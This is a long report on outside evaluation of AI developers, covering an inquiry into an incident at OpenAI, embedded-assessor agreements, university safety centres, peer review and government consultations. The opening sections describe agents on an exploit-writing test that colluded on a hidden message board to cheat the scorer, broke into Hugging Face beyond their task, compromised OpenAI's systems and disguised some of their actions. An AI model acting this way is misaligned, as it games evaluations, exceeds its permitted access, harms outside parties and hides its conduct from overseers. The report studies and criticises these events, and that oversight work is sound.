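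OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board that the agents had secretly shared, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including their private reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to its own researchers too.

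On the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third it received nearly 1,200, some of them repeats, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Until then the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word in the messages, meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was usually the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. If the inquiry had ended after the two planned days, its report would probably have misdescribed one of the main organisers.

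OpenAI paid the investigators no fee, but it let them use its models free of charge to analyse the data. They estimated that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

#### What the investigators concluded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a particular weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to work together. They soon worked out how to produce a correct answer without doing the task, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it.

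Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This corrected the first public account, that they had wanted to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the others. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Agents disguised some of their actions in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small, easily spotted cases, but acknowledged that they might have missed more skilful disguises.

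#### The limits they admitted

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people could not read more than a thousand of them in six days. So the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team sometimes took a while to notice. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous", because it often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was studying. The team found no case of its AI analysts lying, but doubted that it would have noticed.

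The investigators were also missing a little of the data. They estimated that they had just over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board during the week of the attack. OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the final week. This scope left out much more, including the message boards that agents had used in training since May and what agents did to OpenAI's own computers after 13 July.

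The team agreed to answer seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's July proposal, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out three topics that METR had wanted an investigation to cover: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its plans to fix the problem.

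Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the inquiry had arguably missed the most important part of the incident, the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems. He thought this was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether the company had dealt with it. OpenAI covered the full two months in its own report, published the same day, 26 August, but the outside investigators had not seen that report, and checking it was not part of their job.

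OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

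They also knew that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident, and admitted that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders can already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Airlines can't refuse an accident investigation, so investigators don't have to worry that a harsh report will prevent the next one.

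OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and would use what it had learned to improve later investigations. It extended the visit twice, which is good evidence that it wanted a better report. The extensions also show how much the public's knowledge of the attack depended on the company's willingness to lengthen an agreement that had been too short.

### The September pledges

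On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to let independent evaluators into his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes Anthropic's pledge as "employee-level access". Altman's phrase was "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

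Neither phrase has a settled meaning. An employee can usually read internal chat, look through shared code and ask a colleague about something odd, but few can see everything. In October, METR suggested a more useful standard as part of a proposal for assessing unreleased models. Mother Jones reported that METR thought an outsider should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Under this standard, a company could close unrelated projects to the assessor but would have to provide at least as much access as its own staff get for the same work.

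On 22 September, OpenAI set out what it wanted in return, publishing four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one request was for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is normal in computer security, where early publication can help an attacker. An attacker can't do much with a finding that a company's safety argument is wrong, so there is less reason to delay publishing it.

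#### What Anthropic did next

Later in September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Faculty staff would test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, and said it was doing so because the work is important and urgent. It acknowledged that the field had no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool.

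A large consulting firm can supply staff faster than a nonprofit of METR's size. But Anthropic chose Faculty and pays it, just as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

Anthropic was also discussing a trial of some "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. In October, CNA reported that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its models. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's long study of Anthropic's research showed that an assessor with wide access may still be unable to publish the most important things it learns.

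### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak's job had included being OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

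Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and third parties. He feared that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors" as a result. OpenAI disputed the two men's account. It said it remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts could both be partly true, since an employee could break a rule on confidential information by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the employees disclosed, whether OpenAI had authorised it and how clear the rule was. The statement to CNBC doesn't settle this, because it names the policies but doesn't describe what the three employees did.

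If Balesni is right about his colleagues' fear, the dismissals, even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, could weaken later assessments. Outsiders often learn where to look when an employee mentions an undocumented problem. A company can reduce the fear by writing down whom its staff may talk to and what they may say. OpenAI did this in the agreements it announced in November, although its rules also limit those conversations.

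### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord on advanced AI. The company was also under legal pressure from California, which had just sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

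The four assessors have different jobs. Each also works under protocols that OpenAI wrote for embedded assessments in general, marked "common protocol" in the table.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice; six people for four months | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, agreed provisionally | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
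| Access | Selected models and earlier versions, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Versions of the model from one training run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | A handful of models, their reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff interviews and attestation | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or its own proof to publish what they say | Common protocol | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved; common protocol on attestation | Common protocol |
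| Redaction | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Dispute resolution | Common protocol | Common protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | Common protocol |
| Cooling-off periods | Common protocol | Common protocol | Common protocol | Common protocol |
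| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | A report on released models only | Findings as the work progresses |

A *cooling-off period* usually requires people to wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assesses. It could prevent cases like that of a METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. How much it helps depends on its length and on whether it also covers jobs at the company's competitors.

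#### Apollo and METR

Apollo's team will have much more time than the Hugging Face investigators did. If all six people work full-time for four months, they will put in the equivalent of two years of one person's work, compared with less than a month for the earlier inquiry. They will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine the company's control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
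- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo had published a similar plan on 1 October. The summary listed with Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes four claims that every argument for a model's safety must make, and says evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify them. The pilot gives Apollo a good deal of access, but only for a fixed period and for agreed claims and models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because the data might make the company look bad.

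METR will study OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run so far. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run and change its experiments as it learns more, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to answer a fixed list of questions. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study's scope would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

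#### Transluce and Goodfire

Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch behaviour such as deception and cheating. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about that model. The restriction is serious because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal model, it could not tell the public until OpenAI released the model or changed the terms.

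Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent and can complain to it about access or redactions, so it can appeal to someone other than the managers whose work it is assessing. The committee still belongs to a foundation with a large stake in OpenAI, so it is a better check on the managers than on the company as a whole.

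Goodfire is a for-profit company that specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to look for problems during training, and their main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

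Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer by finding faults while the company can still fix them. But helping a developer debug its training is different from judging the result for the public, so it would be clearer to call Goodfire a technical partner and reserve the name "assessor" for groups whose main product is an independent report.

### Apollo's right to describe the limits

Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had stopped working for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the records and report it if found, subject to redaction. If the records were missing or off limits, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement.

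If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. If OpenAI redacts evidence, Apollo may describe how the redaction affects its findings and how well readers can judge them. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess.

Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI a reason to answer. In this respect the terms are better than those in OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts, which kept the contract itself secret.

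The right also has limits. In the example, readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something about its monitoring, but not that the system had failed for a week. They could not tell whether the missing fact was trivial or alarming unless Apollo could explain how much it mattered without revealing it. Apollo could help by stating how confident it would have been with and without the missing evidence.

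### Whether the access matches the pledge

Critics argued that the agreements fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, which she said helps assessors find their blind spots. None would have access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September phrase an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

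Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz was glad that the programme existed and praised OpenAI's choice of partners, but he concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. On the published terms he is right, because an employee doing the same work would not normally need permission for each conversation with a colleague.

In reply, OpenAI said embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access. Transluce also called its pilot a first step and said embedded assessments can't replace public reporting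 and other forms of oversight.

Six people with four claims to check may learn more than six people told to look at everything. However, a narrow scope can leave out evidence the investigators need. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the first set of transcripts seemed suited to the questions, but the investigators understood how the agents had organised themselves only after they received a broader set.

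The dispute over interviews is harder for OpenAI to answer. Apollo can suggest people to interview, and OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI could use its list to keep unrelated secrets from the assessors, but it could also leave out the employees most critical of its safety work. An open invitation doesn't guarantee many interviews either, as METR found at Anthropic in 2025.

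The rule for employees who approach Apollo themselves is more worrying, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone not on the list. An employee who fears the company's reaction would have good reason to stay silent, especially after the October dismissals. OpenAI could keep its control over what assessors publish and still let any employee speak to them in confidence.

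Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. Some differences make sense, because a study of one training run requires different records from a study of alignment tests. There is less reason to vary the rules on whom assessors may interview and what they may publish. Common rules would make it easier to tell whether a reassuring report reflects good safeguards or tighter restrictions on the assessor.

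## Working with universities

Outside researchers who work at a company depend on it for data and often for permission to publish. A university can offer them a salary, students and a respected name without those restrictions. In return, a nonprofit or its donors bring money, computing power, or a research question that no department has taken up. The university also gains power over the work because it employs the researchers.

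### Centres at Berkeley and Cambridge

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of the AI research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell directs it, and its faculty hold ordinary university posts. CHAI's *Our People* page lists Emma Pierson, an assistant professor who asked students to apply to Berkeley's PhD programme if they wanted to work with her. The centre can therefore recruit through the university's highly competitive PhD admissions.

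Donors pay for much of this. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a grant of $5,555,550, which the funder later renewed with $11,955,246 over five years. According to CHAI's *Progress Report* (2023), its student researchers published 32 papers in the year to April 2023. Four finished their doctorates and went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, a research post at Berkeley, and FAR.AI. Donors to such centres are therefore also paying to train future staff for nonprofits and companies.

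Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. CSER's *About us* lists a full-time team of fourteen. Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also houses two other centres. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists an assistant professor among the centre's members. Such a post usually lasts longer than a research grant, so it ties the subject more firmly to the university.

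### LawZero and Mila

LawZero has a looser tie to its academic partner. Yoshua Bengio founded both LawZero and Mila, the research institute where LawZero began. Mila is still LawZero's operating partner, and Mila's president, Valérie Pisano, sits on LawZero's board with Bengio and at least four others. Mila can therefore influence LawZero's decisions but can't close it alone.

The separation suits an organisation that spends heavily on computing. LawZero told The Globe and Mail in February 2026 that computing took up most of its spending. It had raised more than $35 million from donors, and the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to provide more, with over $100 million reportedly under discussion. A separate charity can negotiate such an agreement itself and set its own salaries. But the funding could make LawZero dependent instead on a government that also backs a commercial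 AI developer, Cohere.

### Benchmarks, computing and fellowships

Many collaborations don't need a shared institution. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark released in January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI invited academics to submit very hard questions in their own subjects, offering $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper. Submitters made more than 70,000 attempts. The leading models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly, and these went to human reviewers. The final set has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions.

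No nonprofit could employ that range of experts, and the academics got a publication for a few hours' work. But they had little control over how the organisers would use the benchmark. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer whose models are compared on the benchmark, bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, one of the organisations behind it.

Donors also buy computing for academics. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records a grant of $2,587,634 over three years for the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded Transluce. The Center for AI Safety runs its own computing cluster, which academics can apply to use for free.

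Fellowships place students with mentors outside their departments, who know subjects that those departments may not teach. The mentors get capable help and a chance to spot future colleagues. LawZero, for example, supervised some participants in the MATS programme in summer 2026. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave young researchers two years to explore, and separately funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology.

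Where fellows go afterwards depends on the programme. People from the economics programme at the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford centre, went on to Stanford, MIT, Chicago and other universities. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research group that began at Oxford, lists alumni in government, at think tanks, and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A charity that funds fellowships can therefore supply staff to the companies it worries about, although some of those recruits work on safety.

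### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began in 2005 as a three-year project in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with money from the entrepreneur James Martin. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, shortly before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its first researchers (Sandberg, 2024).

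In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring or raising money. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent, at first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then because of the freeze. FHI employed people on contracts of two or three years, since Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. The short contracts had allowed it to take chances on unusual candidates, but during the freeze they caused FHI to shrink, because it could not replace people who left. According to FHI's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

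Oxford has said little about why. In Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university says only that it regularly considers the best structures for research. Nick Bostrom, the institute's director, told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996 had played a part, and the university said it had not. The email became public in January 2023. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. The freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email can't have started the dispute, though FHI may have lost allies because of it.

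Former staff told Ough they believed the faculty had meant to stifle their work. Sandberg recalls that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI also lost a philanthropic grant for forecasting the spread of COVID-19, partly because it wanted to use the money to hire outside software engineers.

The institute was also at fault. Sandberg admits that FHI invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once helped to run FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its scholars' programme, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The philosophy faculty's chair declined to comment to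 Ough, so most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's people, who are more convincing when they criticise their own institute than when they guess at the faculty's motives.

FHI and its host faculty were also badly matched. FHI had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could influence the world. FHI's senior staff discussed moving to the physics department or a college, or leaving Oxford, but many didn't want to lose the Oxford name. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

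Its researchers dispersed. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center, a new institute for research on the long-term future. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that aims to build safe AI. Others went to AI companies, think tanks and government.

In 2024 Ough cited the Global Priorities Institute as a more conventional centre that had survived under the same faculty's administration. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, despite having published many peer-reviewed papers. Its public history gives no reason for the closure, so it is impossible to tell whether the two cases had the same cause.

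### Why GovAI left

GovAI was FHI's largest team before it became independent in 2021. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more immediate cause. GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, but Oxford said he couldn't also keep his Oxford post, which the centre's university status depended on. GovAI also expected lower administrative costs as a nonprofit, and most of its members already worked elsewhere.

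GovAI's independence from Oxford let Dafoe remain a co-leader while working for a company whose regulation GovAI studied. Oxford's refusal to allow the double appointment would have prevented a serious conflict of interest, whatever the reason for it. GovAI planned to have people withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict, and to choose a board without a majority from industry, government or academia. By its relaunch, it had published a conflict-of-interest policy, Ben Garfinkel had become acting director, and Dafoe was president, an advisory role.

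GovAI lost less by leaving Oxford than it might have. Its annual report for 2020 had praised Oxford's intellectual life and its links with the departments of politics and computer science. After leaving, GovAI stayed in the same building as FHI, its former host, so its staff could keep many of those contacts. It could now hire without the faculty's approval, and it was still operating when Oxford closed FHI.

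### Peer review, reports and forum posts

In *peer review*, an editor or conference sends a paper to other experts, usually anonymous, who can recommend changes or rejection. University careers depend on publishing peer-reviewed papers. Nonprofits more often publish reports on their own websites or post on forums such as LessWrong, where anyone can comment.

The main advantage of a report is speed. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released the model. A journal version would have appeared long after customers had started using the model. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 as a preprint, a paper posted before peer review, and *Nature* published the reviewed version a year later. In that time, the best models' scores on the exam rose from below 10 per cent to nearly 40 per cent.

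Peer review doesn't guarantee that anyone rechecks the data. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, estimated that published research contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers to the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions. The benchmark's makers then ran their own audit, which also covered health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers. FutureHouse posted its criticism online about six months before the *Nature* paper appeared, so readers who waited for the journal would have learned of the problem late.

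Forum scrutiny can be quick but uneven. When GovAI announced its departure from Oxford, a commenter asked how a group co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. The commenter also claimed that DeepMind's parent company was legally obliged to maximise its share price, but struck out the word "legally" 90 minutes later and eventually withdrew the whole claim. It was a good question, and GovAI answered it publicly. But nobody had checked the legal claim before readers saw it, and because commenters choose which posts to respond to, a post may attract no experts.

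Some researchers post their papers online and also submit them for peer review. A CHAI team found a simple strategy for beating AI systems that play the board game Go better than any human. The team posted the paper in November 2022, newspapers covered it the following February, and a leading machine-learning conference accepted it for that summer. Using both routes works well for a self-contained experiment but is harder for METR's reviews of company risk reports, because an anonymous referee couldn't see the confidential evidence.

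### Whether the field is closed to other disciplines

Critics say that AI safety researchers mostly read, fund and cite one another. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues made a detailed version of this case in 2024, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They concluded that these activities reinforce one another, because the field recruits newcomers in the same places where it teaches them which questions matter and whose answers to trust. Their method shows how such a community can sustain its beliefs, but not how many researchers share them.

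Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's 2025 study, *Mind the Gap!*, examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, and about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between them. The second finding is more worrying, because contact between the two groups could largely disappear if a few people changed jobs. The first is less so, since specialists in most subjects write mainly with one another. The figures don't show which group is less willing to work with the other.

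Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh partly answered this criticism in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a wide range of work on practical problems such as making systems robust to unusual inputs. Much of it was unrelated to fears of extinction. This is good evidence that academic AI safety is broader than its critics suggest. But such a review misses much of what appears on forums and nonprofits' websites, where Ahmed and colleagues did much of their research.

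The centres have tried to recruit more widely. CHAI held a workshop in 2022 for 51 people, including specialists in law, health care, defence and philosophy as well as computer scientists. But a centre that belongs to one university department may struggle to employ people from other disciplines. Sandberg says FHI found it almost impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy because of the faculty's rules. He adds that the insistence on conventional academic credentials had in practice blocked some candidates from under-represented groups.

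### Company money in academic research

The best-known studies of companies' influence on academic AI are now several years old. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. It established the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58 per cent) had received a grant or fellowship from a large technology company. The paper compared this funding with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists. Its count shows how common the ties were, but doesn't show that the money changed anyone's findings.

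Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described a broader dependence of universities on industry in *Science* in 2023. About 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Even a professor without company money might therefore need a company's model to study, and the professor's students would probably go on to work for a company.

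More recent figures suggest that this dependence has continued. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024. The *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) of ai@cam, Cambridge's general AI programme, lists Google Research, public funders and the Wellcome Trust as sources of further funding for the programme's projects. Company funding of this kind is normal at universities, though METR would refuse it.

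Universities can still protect some researchers better than a nonprofit can. A tenured professor who angers a company or donor keeps their job and salary, but a researcher on a two-year contract has no such security, particularly if the research depends on one foundation's grant or a developer's free credits. Anyone judging an academic's independence therefore needs to know who pays them, how long their contract lasts and who supplies their models.

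### Who has the means to evaluate AI

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Africa. They searched more than 200 sources and found 12 projects between 2022 and 2025 that were documented well enough to analyse. For each project, three researchers separately recorded who had designed the evaluation and who controlled the computing, data, money and model access it needed. They then judged how freely the African participants could choose, run, publish and repeat the work.

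| Project | Who designed it | Where the resources came from | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAfriSenti, at two South African universities | African team | Universities' hardware and cloud services | High |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition, Uganda | African team | Foundation grant | High |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM, South Africa | African team | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Uhura, a language benchmark | African team | Provider credits, including free ones from OpenAI | Partial |
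| Kenya's part in a 2025 test of AI agents | Shared | The institutes leading the test | Minimal |

African researchers led the design of eight of the 12 projects, but only SAfriSenti and Sunbird were highly independent. Uhura's team tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic using free credits from OpenAI, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. A critical result could therefore have put the team's next study at risk.

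The successful projects were not expensive. Sunbird's main experiment used about 20 hours on advanced chips, and SAfriSenti had no outside funding, though its reliance on volunteers limited its size. In another case, researchers in Barcelona used a single consumer graphics card to test a model on ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. They credited African colleagues with collecting the images, but not with designing the study or analysing the results. Cheap hardware alone would not have given the hospitals the expertise or authority to run the evaluation themselves.

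Being in a rich country doesn't guarantee control either. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by ten government AI institutes. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the tests, and none of Canada doing so. Published documents can't show whether either country wanted a larger part. In the 2025 exercise, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part to check the Telugu and Hindi scores.

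The study has three limitations. It counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so the link it finds between independence and control over resources is partly true by definition, as it acknowledges. Two of its authors work at the University of the Witwatersrand, one of the universities behind SAfriSenti. The study also treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while the grant lasts, although FHI's experience shows that a host can prevent a centre from spending one.

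They recommend that partners in joint tests get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have clear rights to publish. They also want funders to pay for permanent teams and equipment over several years. None of the 12 projects had documented a permanent evaluation team with its own computing and a multi-year mandate, so most would have to find new resources before testing the next generation of models.

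## Advising and testing for governments

Many of the nonprofits that assess AI companies also help governments that test or regulate AI. Some of this help is free, such as comments on draft guidance, and some is provided under contracts worth up to £5 million. Nonprofits also lose staff to government and sometimes recruit officials.

### Consultations and consortia

US agencies commonly publish a draft and let anyone comment on it. They must respond to significant comments when making a binding rule, but not when writing voluntary guidance.

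In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on how developers can stop people misusing powerful models. METR suggested fuller advice on bringing out a model's abilities during a test and making its safeguards robust. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended reordering the draft's seven objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on malicious users but called for later guidance on accidents and misalignment. Schuett, Williams and colleagues replied for GovAI in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. GovAI had already sent NIST two other sets of comments that year.

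The institute published a second draft of its guidance on 15 January 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with the advocacy group's earlier advice, including more detail on timing across a model's life. IAPS had asked for something similar, so neither group can claim sole credit, and a group's account of its own influence is weak evidence. Donald Trump became president on 20 January, and in June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission, which included resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

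In October 2024, METR commented on a proposed Commerce Department rule requiring developers to report on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters. The proposal depended on an executive order by President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

In March 2025, METR sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its suggested priorities for Trump's AI Action Plan. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, so METR's effect on the plan is nearly impossible to trace.

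Joining an expert consortium gives a nonprofit more regular contact with officials. METR belongs to the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up in February 2024, whose members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise without pay. But the consortium began with more than 200 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, so membership gives a small nonprofit little power. METR also belongs to a state body, the California Cybersecurity Task Force.

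### The European AI Office's contracts

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can run its own evaluations of general-purpose models, and the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or restrict a model's availability. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

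To use these powers, the AI Office needs tests that would hold up if a company disputed them. It employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In 2025 the Office invited bids for technical help, in six lots worth a total of €9.08 million, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. Five lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and risks to society. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents.

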